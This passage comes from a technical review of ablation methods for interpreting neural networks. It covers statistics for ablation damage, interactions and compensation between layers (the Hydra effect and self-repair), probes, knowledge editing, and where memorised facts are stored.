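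Huang did this with GPT-2's 144 attention heads. Removing one of the five heads whose removal did the most damage on the first 100 copying examples lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the other 100 by an average of 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had an average that high, and the average for random heads from the same layers was 0.051 nats. These comparisons took almost no extra compute, because Huang averaged the effects already measured for single heads rather than removing five heads at once.

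The heads mattered for copying in both of Huang's runs, but there was no good evidence that they mattered only for copying. In the first run, their effect on copying exceeded their effect on the addition task by 0.139 nats (p = 0.078). In a larger run, whose plan Huang fixed in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The same test did find specificity to copying in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model.

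Since both versions of the network answer the same questions, the interval should be based on the questions whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number of the $n$ questions that go from right to wrong after an ablation, and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. The damage is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

If 500 questions give $b = 40$ and $c = 20$, the damage is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7. If the intact accuracy is 70%, a tester who treated the two scores as coming from different questions would get an interval from about −2 to 10 and might wrongly dismiss the effect.

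This interval covers only the choice of questions. Deleting a layer gives the same network every time, but results can vary between runs when a test adds noise, draws random weights, samples written answers or chooses calibration data, so those tests need repeats. In Mishra's 7B models, the standard deviation between repeats was about 20 points. With three repeats, the average is uncertain by more than 10 points, however many questions the model answers. A claim about a type of network, rather than one set of weights, also needs tests on several separately trained networks.

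An average score can hide severe damage at a few positions in the text. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports removing up to seven experts from single layers of the language model OLMoE. Experts are alternative feed-forward parts of a layer that each process only some of the tokens. At layer 15, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at the median position but by 2.6 nats or more at the worst-affected 5% of positions. Reporting the median and the upper tail along with the mean shows such uneven damage, and reading the worst-affected passages may show what they have in common.

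None of these controls helps if the code changes the wrong values. Huang found a program that was meant to zero one attention head but acted after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead. Its results barely correlated with those of the corrected program (0.057), and the two programs' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A tester can catch such mistakes by checking that the ablation changes only the intended values at the point where it acts, and that undoing it restores the intact network's output exactly.

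## When other layers compensate or share the work

Ablating a single layer can cause no damage even if that layer holds information the task needs. Another layer may supply the same information, or later layers may change their output to compensate. To detect either effect, a tester has to ablate several layers together or examine how the rest of the network changes after an ablation.

### The interaction of two layers

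Let $D(1,2)$ be the damage from ablating layers 1 and 2 together. Their interaction is

$$I(1,2) = D(1,2) - D(1) - D(2).$$

The damage from ablating layers together, minus the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone, is zero when the damages are additive. A positive value means the joint ablation does more harm than that sum, and a negative value means it does less.

Suppose two small networks answer a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes" for half the examples. Both score 100% when intact and 50% without information about the input, because each then gives the same answer every time.

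In the parallel network, layers 1 and 2 each compute the answer and add it, as +1 or −1, to a running total. The sign of the total is the output. Zeroing either layer leaves the sign correct, but zeroing both makes the total 0 for every input. In the serial network, layer 1 extracts a feature, layer 2 turns that feature into the answer, and no path bypasses either layer. Zeroing either layer makes the output constant, and zeroing the other as well changes nothing further.

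| Network | $D(1)$ | $D(2)$ | $D(1,2)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Serial | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

A tester who ablated one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither layer of the parallel network matters. If the tester instead ablated both layers and then restored one, accuracy would recover fully in the parallel network but not at all in the serial one, wrongly suggesting that neither serial layer matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that damaging parts of an intact network cannot identify every member of a parallel group in a circuit, and that restoring parts of a damaged network cannot identify every member of a serial group.

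The sign of the interaction also depends on the performance measure. Suppose two layers each add 2 to the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's, and the rest of the network contributes −1. The margin is 3 with both layers, 1 without one of them and −1 without both. The answer changes only when both are gone, so the interaction in accuracy is positive, even though the effects on the margin are additive and the two layers may carry quite different information. Accuracy that has already fallen to chance cannot fall further, so any two very harmful ablations will interact negatively. It is therefore worth calculating the interaction for the margin or the log-probability as well.

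With three layers there is a further term:

$$D(1,2,3) = D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + I(1,2) + I(1,3) + I(2,3) + I(1,2,3).$$

If three layers hold copies of the answer and any one is enough, every term on the right is zero except the last, which is 50. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that joint damage always splits into terms of this kind, for any number of components. They also show that ablating more components can do less damage. When GPT-2 small had to continue a sentence with the right name, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads lowered that name's margin by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit did.

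### Pairs and groups in a trained network

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured every pair of blocks in the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier with six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks. The Mamba blocks process the image as a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced block outputs with their averages and scored the model on 50,000 ImageNet images.

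Removing one block cost 0.34 percentage points of accuracy on average. Removing all six attention blocks cost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate drops, and removing all six Mamba blocks cost 3.9 points, nearly four times the sum. Of the 66 pairs, nine interacted significantly. In all nine, the joint removal did more harm than the sum, and both blocks were of the same type. (Kousar and Zia subtract changes in accuracy instead of damages, so their interactions have the opposite sign.)

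A control experiment weakens the case that these pairs share the same information. Kousar and Zia shuffled the channels of the disturbance that each ablation causes, which keeps its size but breaks its connection with what the block computed. They used the same shuffle for both blocks in a pair, so the two disturbances stayed as closely aligned as before. Only one of the four strongest pairs interacted significantly more under real ablation than under the shuffled version. For the other three, two aligned disturbances of that size were enough to produce most of the effect, whatever the blocks had computed. The control weakens the results for whole groups less, because the shuffled disturbances compounded to only 1.6 times the sum for the Mamba blocks and 2.5 times for the attention blocks.

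Interactions also help predict the effect of larger ablations. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports the effects of disturbing ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. A predictive model with interaction terms for all 45 pairs of rows predicted the effect of new combinations substantially better than a flexible model in which the rows acted separately.

### The Hydra effect

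In the networks above, the remaining layers work as they did before. McGrath and colleagues found that layers of a language model can also change their output after another layer is ablated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The researchers tested a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the logit of its top answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

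*The Hydra Effect* compares two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, calculated by multiplying that output by the matrix that produces the model's predictions, with the final normalisation held at its usual scale. The ablation effect is the fall in the logit when the layer's output is resampled and all the later layers can respond. The researchers expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers.

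To find out why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. For example, when they ablated layer 18's attention, layer 20's attention contributed substantially more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

In the intact model, many late feed-forward layers lowered the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation there was less to erase, and these layers lowered the logit less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the reduced erasure and the extra contribution from attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Feed-forward layers accounted for more of the response as depth increased. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 23, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers, and the size of the loss explained 92% of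 the variance in the size of the response.

The drop in a logit after ablation can measure a layer's net contribution fairly or understate it, depending on how later layers respond. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is a fair measure of the attention layer's net contribution because the intact model gained only 0.3 from the pair. Now suppose instead that the later layer adds 0.7 only when the attention layer is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the attention layer was contributing 1.

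The 70% figure refers to the logit of one token, not to accuracy. It also excludes anything a layer supplies to later layers instead of to the output. Early layers had large ablation effects but almost no direct effect, so we can learn little about them from this method.

Researchers who earlier saw backup behaviour in GPT-2 suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues also found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is at least not necessary for it.

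### Normalisation and noise

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and looked for the same effect, which they call self-repair. They define it as the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

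Some of it needs no response from any other layer. The final normalisation divides the running total of layer outputs by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the total's length. If an ablation shortens the total, the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step, the change in the logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta e,$$

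where $\Delta e$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. With a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit rises by 0.20 and falls by 0.51. The net loss is 0.31, so a 2% change in scale has made up for more than a third of the head's contribution.

On the tokens where each head contributed most, normalisation made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda limited each value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they treat the result as a rough indication. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the normalisation scale fell on all of the tokens where the head contributed most after zero ablation, and on about 91% of them after resampling. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even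 though the head had been contributing to it.

Self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. It sometimes more than made up for the loss, and for some heads it was not clearly related to the head's direct effect. In one late layer, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

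### What recent studies have changed

Work from 2026 confirms that compensation is common, but several results suggest that much of it is already present before anyone removes anything.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, without ablation, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern appeared in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. When they strengthened one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, most clearly in early layers. They caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this reversal may have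 a separate cause.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has one main explanation after all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) to the activation for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured what a later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict at each step. The result was close to a straight line:

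$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, so the unit helped the verdict more as the main neurons helped less. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, whereas a backup that stayed idle until the main neurons failed would have produced a flat stretch and then a rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units counteract the main neurons all the time, and that an ablation merely removes this opposition.

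They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's circuit for the names task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also reports a gradual response in that circuit. As the researchers turned down the main heads in four steps, the harm from removing the backup heads rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, while random heads showed no such rise. But the backup heads already helped a little in the intact model, and their contribution roughly doubled. This fits a constant opposition that the ablation releases equally as well as a backup that responds in proportion to what is missing. The steady rise rules out a sudden switch, but Ahmad and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, and their main evidence comes from a single task.

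Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because removing a head's signal usually shortens the running total, while swapping a signal for its opposite, as Ahmad and colleagues did, may not.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the separate sources of compensation in the names task. They split the fall in the right name's margin, $H$, into

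$$H = C - R - B - N,$$

where $C$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. $R$ is the relief from heads that normally hold the right name's score down, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

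Compensation also weakened as models grew. After a loss of 0.5 logits, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters recovered slightly more than the full amount, while the 12-billion-parameter version was still down 0.38 logits. A layer that looks dispensable in a small model may therefore matter in a larger one of the same design.

The same problem affects rounding tests. Gupta and colleagues reduced ten heads of the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor scale. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. A tester who saw only the output would have greatly underestimated the damage to the heads.

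Later layers do not always compensate for a skipped one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data, and compared the prediction just after the skipped layer with the final one. Some predictions recovered by the end, but those of TabPFN (2.5) typically did not when the skipped layer was an early one.

### Three causes of a small drop

An ablation may leave accuracy unchanged because another component already carried the same information, because later layers changed their output in response, or because normalisation scaled up the remaining signal. To separate these causes, the tester repeats the ablation while freezing parts of the network by overwriting their outputs with values saved from the intact run.

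Suppose the intact margin is 4 and the ablated layer contributed 2 of it directly. In the first row of the table, the duplicate supplies the other 2. In the second row, the later layer adds 2 only after the ablation. The normalisation scale stays the same in these two rows, but in the third row the ablation reduces it by a third.

| Cause | Margin after ablation | With later layers frozen | With later layers and scale frozen |
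|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate that was always active | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response by a later layer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescaling by normalisation | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The model answers correctly in every cell, so accuracy cannot distinguish the causes. If the margin falls when the tester freezes the later layers, this suggests that those layers were compensating for the ablation. If it falls only when the tester also freezes the scale, this suggests that normalisation was compensating. If the margin is the same in all three runs, the tester can ablate the suspected duplicate layer alone, and then both layers together, to see whether the duplicate carried the rest of the information.

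Comparing the later layer's contribution before and after ablation shows how it compensated. If the contribution was negative and moved towards zero, the layer opposed the answer less. If it was near zero and became positive, the layer began to support the answer. Ablating the earlier layer in steps shows whether this change was sudden or gradual.

Freezing the layers is better than just adding up the changes in their outputs, because those changes can cancel, as the effects of single neurons do. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues found that the direct contributions of the remaining attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits in total after an ablation. But freezing the main backup heads increased the damage by about 0.30.

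### What the joint tests cost

The table counts scoring runs for a network of $L$ layers, including one run of the intact network.

| Design | Runs | With 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers and all pairs | $1 + L + L(L-1)/2$ | 529 |
| Cumulative removal in $K$ orders | $1 + KL$ | 129 for 4 orders |
| Shapley values from $K$ random orders | $1 + KL$ | 1,921 for 60 orders |
| Each layer ablated normally, with later layers frozen, and with the scale frozen too | $1 + 3L$ | 97 |

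Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to score their image classifier once, so testing all 66 pairs of layers would take a little over two hours. Scoring a language model's written answers takes far longer. Nepal and colleagues needed 4 to 11 hours for one pass over a model's layers, and at that rate all the pairs in a 32-layer model would take roughly 60 to 170 hours. Even then, the tester would miss a group of three layers if any one of them is enough on its own.

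Cumulative removal distinguishes the two networks when it is run in both directions. In the parallel network, all 50 points of damage appear when the second layer is removed, whichever layer that is, while in the serial network they appear when the first is removed. In a deep network, though, the score may fall to chance after a few removals, and every layer removed after that will look harmless. Testing more removal orders helps, but a handful of orders covers few of the possible combinations of layers.

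**Shapley values.** The average over random orders that *All for 1-Bit* uses for rounding works for ablation too. If $P_k$ is the set of layers removed before layer $\ell$ in order $k$, the estimate is

$$\phi(\ell) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ D(P_k \cup \{\ell\}) - D(P_k) \right].$$

When the effects of all layers add up, a layer's average increment equals its single-layer damage, as *All for 1-Bit* points out. Duplicate layers no longer score zero, but each layer gets 25 points in both the parallel and the serial network. The average therefore cannot show whether two layers duplicate each other or depend on each other. A tester who keeps the individual increments can still see the difference. In either network, each increment is 0 or 50 with equal probability, so the standard error of the average over 60 orders is about 3 points.

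Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for Shapley estimates. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removes at most four layers at a time and samples mainly neighbouring ones. According to the paper, this overestimates the values because it leaves out many contributions near zero, but the ranking stays accurate. The method would miss information copied across five layers, because at least one copy would always remain. *CoopQ* (2025) reuses its samples to estimate how pairs of layers interact when rounded to 2 or 4 bits. This requires fewer runs, but the estimate is based on how the layers' sampled effects vary together and is only a proxy for ablating each pair.

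Freezing later layers at their original outputs takes little compute, but it blocks the damage that would pass through those layers as well as their compensation. In the serial network, if the tester removes layer 1 and freezes layer 2, the network still gives the right answer even though layer 1 is essential. The frozen runs measure only what a layer sends directly to the output, so the tester should always report the ordinary ablation results alongside them.

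When only one layer is in question, a test based on *Conditional Co-Ablation* needs fewer runs. The tester keeps that layer ablated and ablates each of the others one at a time, which takes 31 more runs in a 32-layer network. If ablating a layer now does much more damage than it did in the intact network, that layer is a candidate backup. If no layer stands out, two or more backups may still be compensating for each other's removal, and the tester can check by also removing the most likely candidate and repeating the scan.

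## Whether the damage shows where information is stored

A tester who has allowed for compensation can say how much a network needs a layer for a given task. Researchers often also conclude that the layer stores the information the task requires. That conclusion depends on extra assumptions, and it is easy to design a small network in which one of them is false.

### The argument and its premises

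Suppose a network names the capitals of 200 countries, and its accuracy collapses when a tester removes one layer. The argument that this layer stores the capitals goes like this:

1. The network can name the capitals only if it has information about them.
2. It fails without the layer because it no longer has that information.
3. Information that a network loses along with a layer must have been in that layer's weights.
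4. Therefore the layer's weights hold the information about the capitals.

The first premise is safe if the network has to write the capitals itself and cannot guess from a list of options, but the other two are less safe.

A network can fail at a task while it still has the information the task needs. Suppose the layer only multiplies its input by 100, because the next layer ignores anything below 50. Without the multiplication, the network names no capitals, although its activations still identify the right ones. The multiplier cannot store which capital belongs to which country, because it is a single number of perhaps 16 bits. There are 200! ways to match 200 countries with 200 capitals, so recording the right one takes $\log_2(200!)$, or about 1,245, bits.

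The layer may also have passed the information on without storing it. Suppose an earlier layer holds the table of capitals and produces the answer at the position of the country's name. A later layer copies the answer to the end of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction, and nothing else carries it there. Removing the later layer reduces accuracy to zero, but its weights would be the same if the table contained the wrong capitals or listed rivers instead. This suggests that a layer's weights store a fact only if training on a different fact would have changed them in a way that affects the answer.

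The argument also depends on the information being in a single layer. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question with the sign of $u \times v$, where one layer supplies $u$ and another supplies $v$, each +1 or −1. If the answer is yes, training may end with both at +1 or both at −1. If the answer is no, either one may be +1 and the other −1. When the two outcomes are equally likely in each case, knowing $u$ alone doesn't help predict the answer. The network needs both layers because the fact is stored only in the two together.

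Conversely, if removing a layer does no harm, the layer may still store relevant information, because another layer may compensate for the loss or the task may not use what the layer stores. For example, a test on capital cities could miss a layer that stores facts about rivers.

### What a probe reads and what the model needs

Some researchers try to strengthen the argument with a probe. If a probe can read a property from a layer's activations, and deleting what the probe reads harms performance on the task, the information seems to be both present and in use. Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that the usual deletion leaves the information in place.

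A linear probe reads a property along one direction in the activations $h$. The tester deletes that direction, written as a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, by computing

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

In Jiang's example, a layer writes the answer $y$ twice, so $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. The task score collapses if the later layers use the first copy and does not change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$, because $y$ is still present in both cases.

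The remedy is to train a new probe on the activations after the deletion. In small networks trained on three tasks, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case that Jiang checked. For example, in a four-layer Mamba network that tracks whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it.

Jiang also fine-tuned larger pretrained models to give the current nesting depth in a string of brackets, then deleted the probe's direction from one layer at a time. The table shows means and standard deviations over four training runs, with layers numbered from 0.

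| Model | Last layer | Most accurate probe | Most harmful deletion | Accuracy lost there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | Layer 11 (98.8%) | Layer 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | Layer 23 (99.0%) | Layer 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | Layer 22 (98.8%) | Layer 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

As a control, Jiang deleted random directions at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, which lowered performance by only 0.4 points, so the damage at that layer came from deleting the probe's direction in particular. At Mamba's last layer, the probe was almost perfect, yet deleting its direction lowered performance by only 0.67 points.

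The Mamba result is more convincing. Pythia's probes already recovered the depth accurately in the first few layers, so the most accurate probe is only slightly better than many others. A probe near the end should also do well in any network that has learned the task, since the network has to produce its answer from those activations. As Jiang acknowledges, the comparison shows where the network is vulnerable to losing one direction, which is different from where it needs the information.

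To test whether the networks need the information a probe finds, Jiang used an existing method that deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. The control deletes the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and another that combines permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance, which understated the networks' need for the information. Deleting the whole set removed 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions.

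The tenth combination, Mamba on the odd-or-even task, varied a lot between runs. In one run, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to guessing, after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. It may have held the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the larger models, the method often reached its limit of 256 directions before the probes failed, so those results probably understate the need.

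The same check is useful when a tester ablates a whole layer. In a network with residual connections, information from earlier layers can bypass the ablated one, and a probe trained on the activations after the ablation shows whether it does. The probe and the ablation must act on the same activations. Jiang points out that a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total, so a tester who saves only that total reads one layer too early. This mistake matters when comparing peaks a few layers apart.

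Probe accuracy can also appear to predict which layers are most sensitive to rounding because of how the test is set up. Suppose a tester finds the layer where a probe identifies parts of speech most accurately, then rounds each layer in turn and measures how much the probe's accuracy at that best layer falls. Rounding a later layer cannot affect the score, because later layers run afterwards. All the measured damage will therefore be at or before the best layer, whatever the model uses for its own predictions. A fairer test would score the model's own answers and compare a probe-guided allocation of bits with random allocations that use the same total. That could work for a narrow task such as finding names in a text, but for general-knowledge questions it is not clear which property to probe.

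### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

If a test finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model. They located each fact with causal tracing, which, as described earlier, corrupts the subject's name and then restores a few layers. They then edited the facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer. They measured each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved.

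At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures overstate the case. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving plenty to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to an ablation test.

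They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the score for Paris. An edit in layer 15 that adds 10 to the score for Rome changes the answer, but the weights that favour Paris are still there. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact.

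Causal tracing can still be useful. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing teach us different things, and that tracing has shown that the last word of the subject is important. Tracing also works on activations, which show where information passes through the model, while the weights that produced that information may be in earlier layers.

### How well random locations work

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at each location. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Most researchers would take that as strong evidence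 that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

They then trained the best edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to matching the results of training the same kind of edit across all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each worked as well on its own as the full training, though a probe could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. The chosen heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice scores.

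The random control in the first experiment was unfair because the simple edit was built from the same activation statistics used to select the heads. Anyone who uses an edit to confirm the result of a layer test should optimise the edit equally well at several other layers.

Later work on facts also suggests that the best layer for editing a fact may not be where the model stores it. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both, tracing and editing identified feed-forward parts in the early to middle layers. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but were not identical, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best layer for editing, however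 different their content, and that existing selection methods fail to find it. If each fact were easiest to edit where the model stored it, most facts would be in the same layer, but it seems more likely that some layers are good places to intervene regardless of where facts are stored.

Tracing can still improve on a poor default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma3, a model that handles text and images. Edits to the traced layers took effect slightly more often (95.22 against 94.77) and scored 4.1 points higher on one measure of generalisation, but 2.4 points lower on one measure of whether other knowledge stayed unchanged. Choosing layers separately for each input gave the best score on the first two measures. None of these differences shows where the model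 stored the facts.

### Whether memorised examples sit in particular layers

Facts in a language model are hard to study because nobody knows exactly how the model learned them. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues instead trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had random wrong labels. A network can reproduce those labels only by memorising them, and earlier work had suggested that this memorisation happens in the last few layers.

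They first reset one layer at a time to weights saved earlier in training, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Resetting the final layers did little harm to the networks' recall of the memorised labels. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of those labels by the 30th of 50 passes through the data, yet resetting a single layer to weights from before that point often didn't reduce the score. The layers that mattered differed between the three network designs, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

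In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels it had learned, so the information about them must have been in the other layers.

If the wrong labels do not come back, however, we can't conclude that the layer had stored them, because retraining may have found a different solution. This happened with layer 5 of a network trained on handwritten digits. The network recovered more than 70% of the wrong labels during retraining, but by the end it gave fewer than 10%. Someone who saw only the final score might have concluded that the layer stored the memorised labels.

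The retraining test is a useful addition to layer ablation because it can show that a layer is redundant even when removing it breaks the network. But it tests one layer at a time, so it would miss a label stored in two layers.

Maini and colleagues then zeroed channels one by one, starting with the most important, until the network changed its answer. This took 5.1 channels on average for a memorised label and 15.7 for a correct one, and the channels were scattered over many layers. They concluded that memorisation is confined to a few units spread through the network. But the network may just be less confident in its memorised answers, so that removing fewer units changes them. The experiment shows which units the answers depend on but, like a layer test, it doesn't show whether those units store the information.

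They also showed that a designer can decide where memorisation goes. They reserved certain units for particular training examples and switched them off after training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only from 99.9% to 90.8%. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. This does not show where ordinary training puts the same information.

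Other work does not settle where networks memorise, and the general claim that the last layers do so is not well supported. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes that memorisation can be localised, although researchers do not agree on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) studied 12 language classification tasks and found that the location depends on the task. It suggests that some of the disagreement comes from different experimental designs and definitions of memorisation.

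### Models in which the storage location is known

A method for locating information is difficult to check unless the true location is known. Comparing it with another such method shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before training. They further trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details about invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

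Boglioni and colleagues used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a trained model. Existing methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. When the researchers gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the information well and resisted the attacks.

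Location therefore seems to matter more for erasing information than for overriding it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments that seem to contradict this, in which changing randomly selected regions worked just as well as changing the regions that had seemed to hold the information. If those experiments judged success mainly by the model's answers, however, the random edits may only have hidden the information rather than erasing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for editing the layers that look a fact up instead of the later ones that extract it from the activations, because an attacker might find another way to extract it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as only one factor in choosing which weights to change.

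The *LACUNA* models are artificial in that the permitted weights for each group are scattered at random over nearly all the layers, so there is no single correct layer to find. This could make the models a good control for layer tests. If removing one layer harmed recall of the invented details far more than removing any other, the tester could check how much the permitted weights in that layer had changed during training. If they had changed no more than those in other layers, the damage would probably reflect the layer's role in processing.

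### Counting the information in the weights

In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) formally define the information in weights as, roughly, the length of the shortest description of the weights that keeps the loss within a chosen tolerance. If a set of weights can be changed freely without raising the loss, those weights hold no information about the task. If tiny changes to them raise the loss a lot, the description has to record those weights precisely.

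The definition requires a code, given by a probability distribution $P$ over weights that the tester chooses before seeing the data. Weights that are likely under $P$ have short descriptions. After training, the tester chooses a second distribution, $Q$, which spreads out around the trained weights and so says how precisely to record them. The best $Q$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

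The first term is the average loss with weights drawn from $Q$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and here gives the length of the description. The number $\beta$ sets how much extra loss the tester will accept for a shorter description. For the best $Q$, the divergence is the information in the weights at that $\beta$.

A single weight shows how this works. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ at the trained value, so noise with variance $v$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hv$ on average. If $P$ is a normal distribution with a large variance $\lambda^2$, the description length is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda^2/v)$ plus terms that hardly depend on $v$. The tester therefore minimises

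$$\tfrac{1}{2} h v - \tfrac{\beta}{2} \ln v,$$

which gives $v = \beta/h$. A weight with four times the curvature can tolerate a quarter of the noise variance, and recording it takes one more bit.

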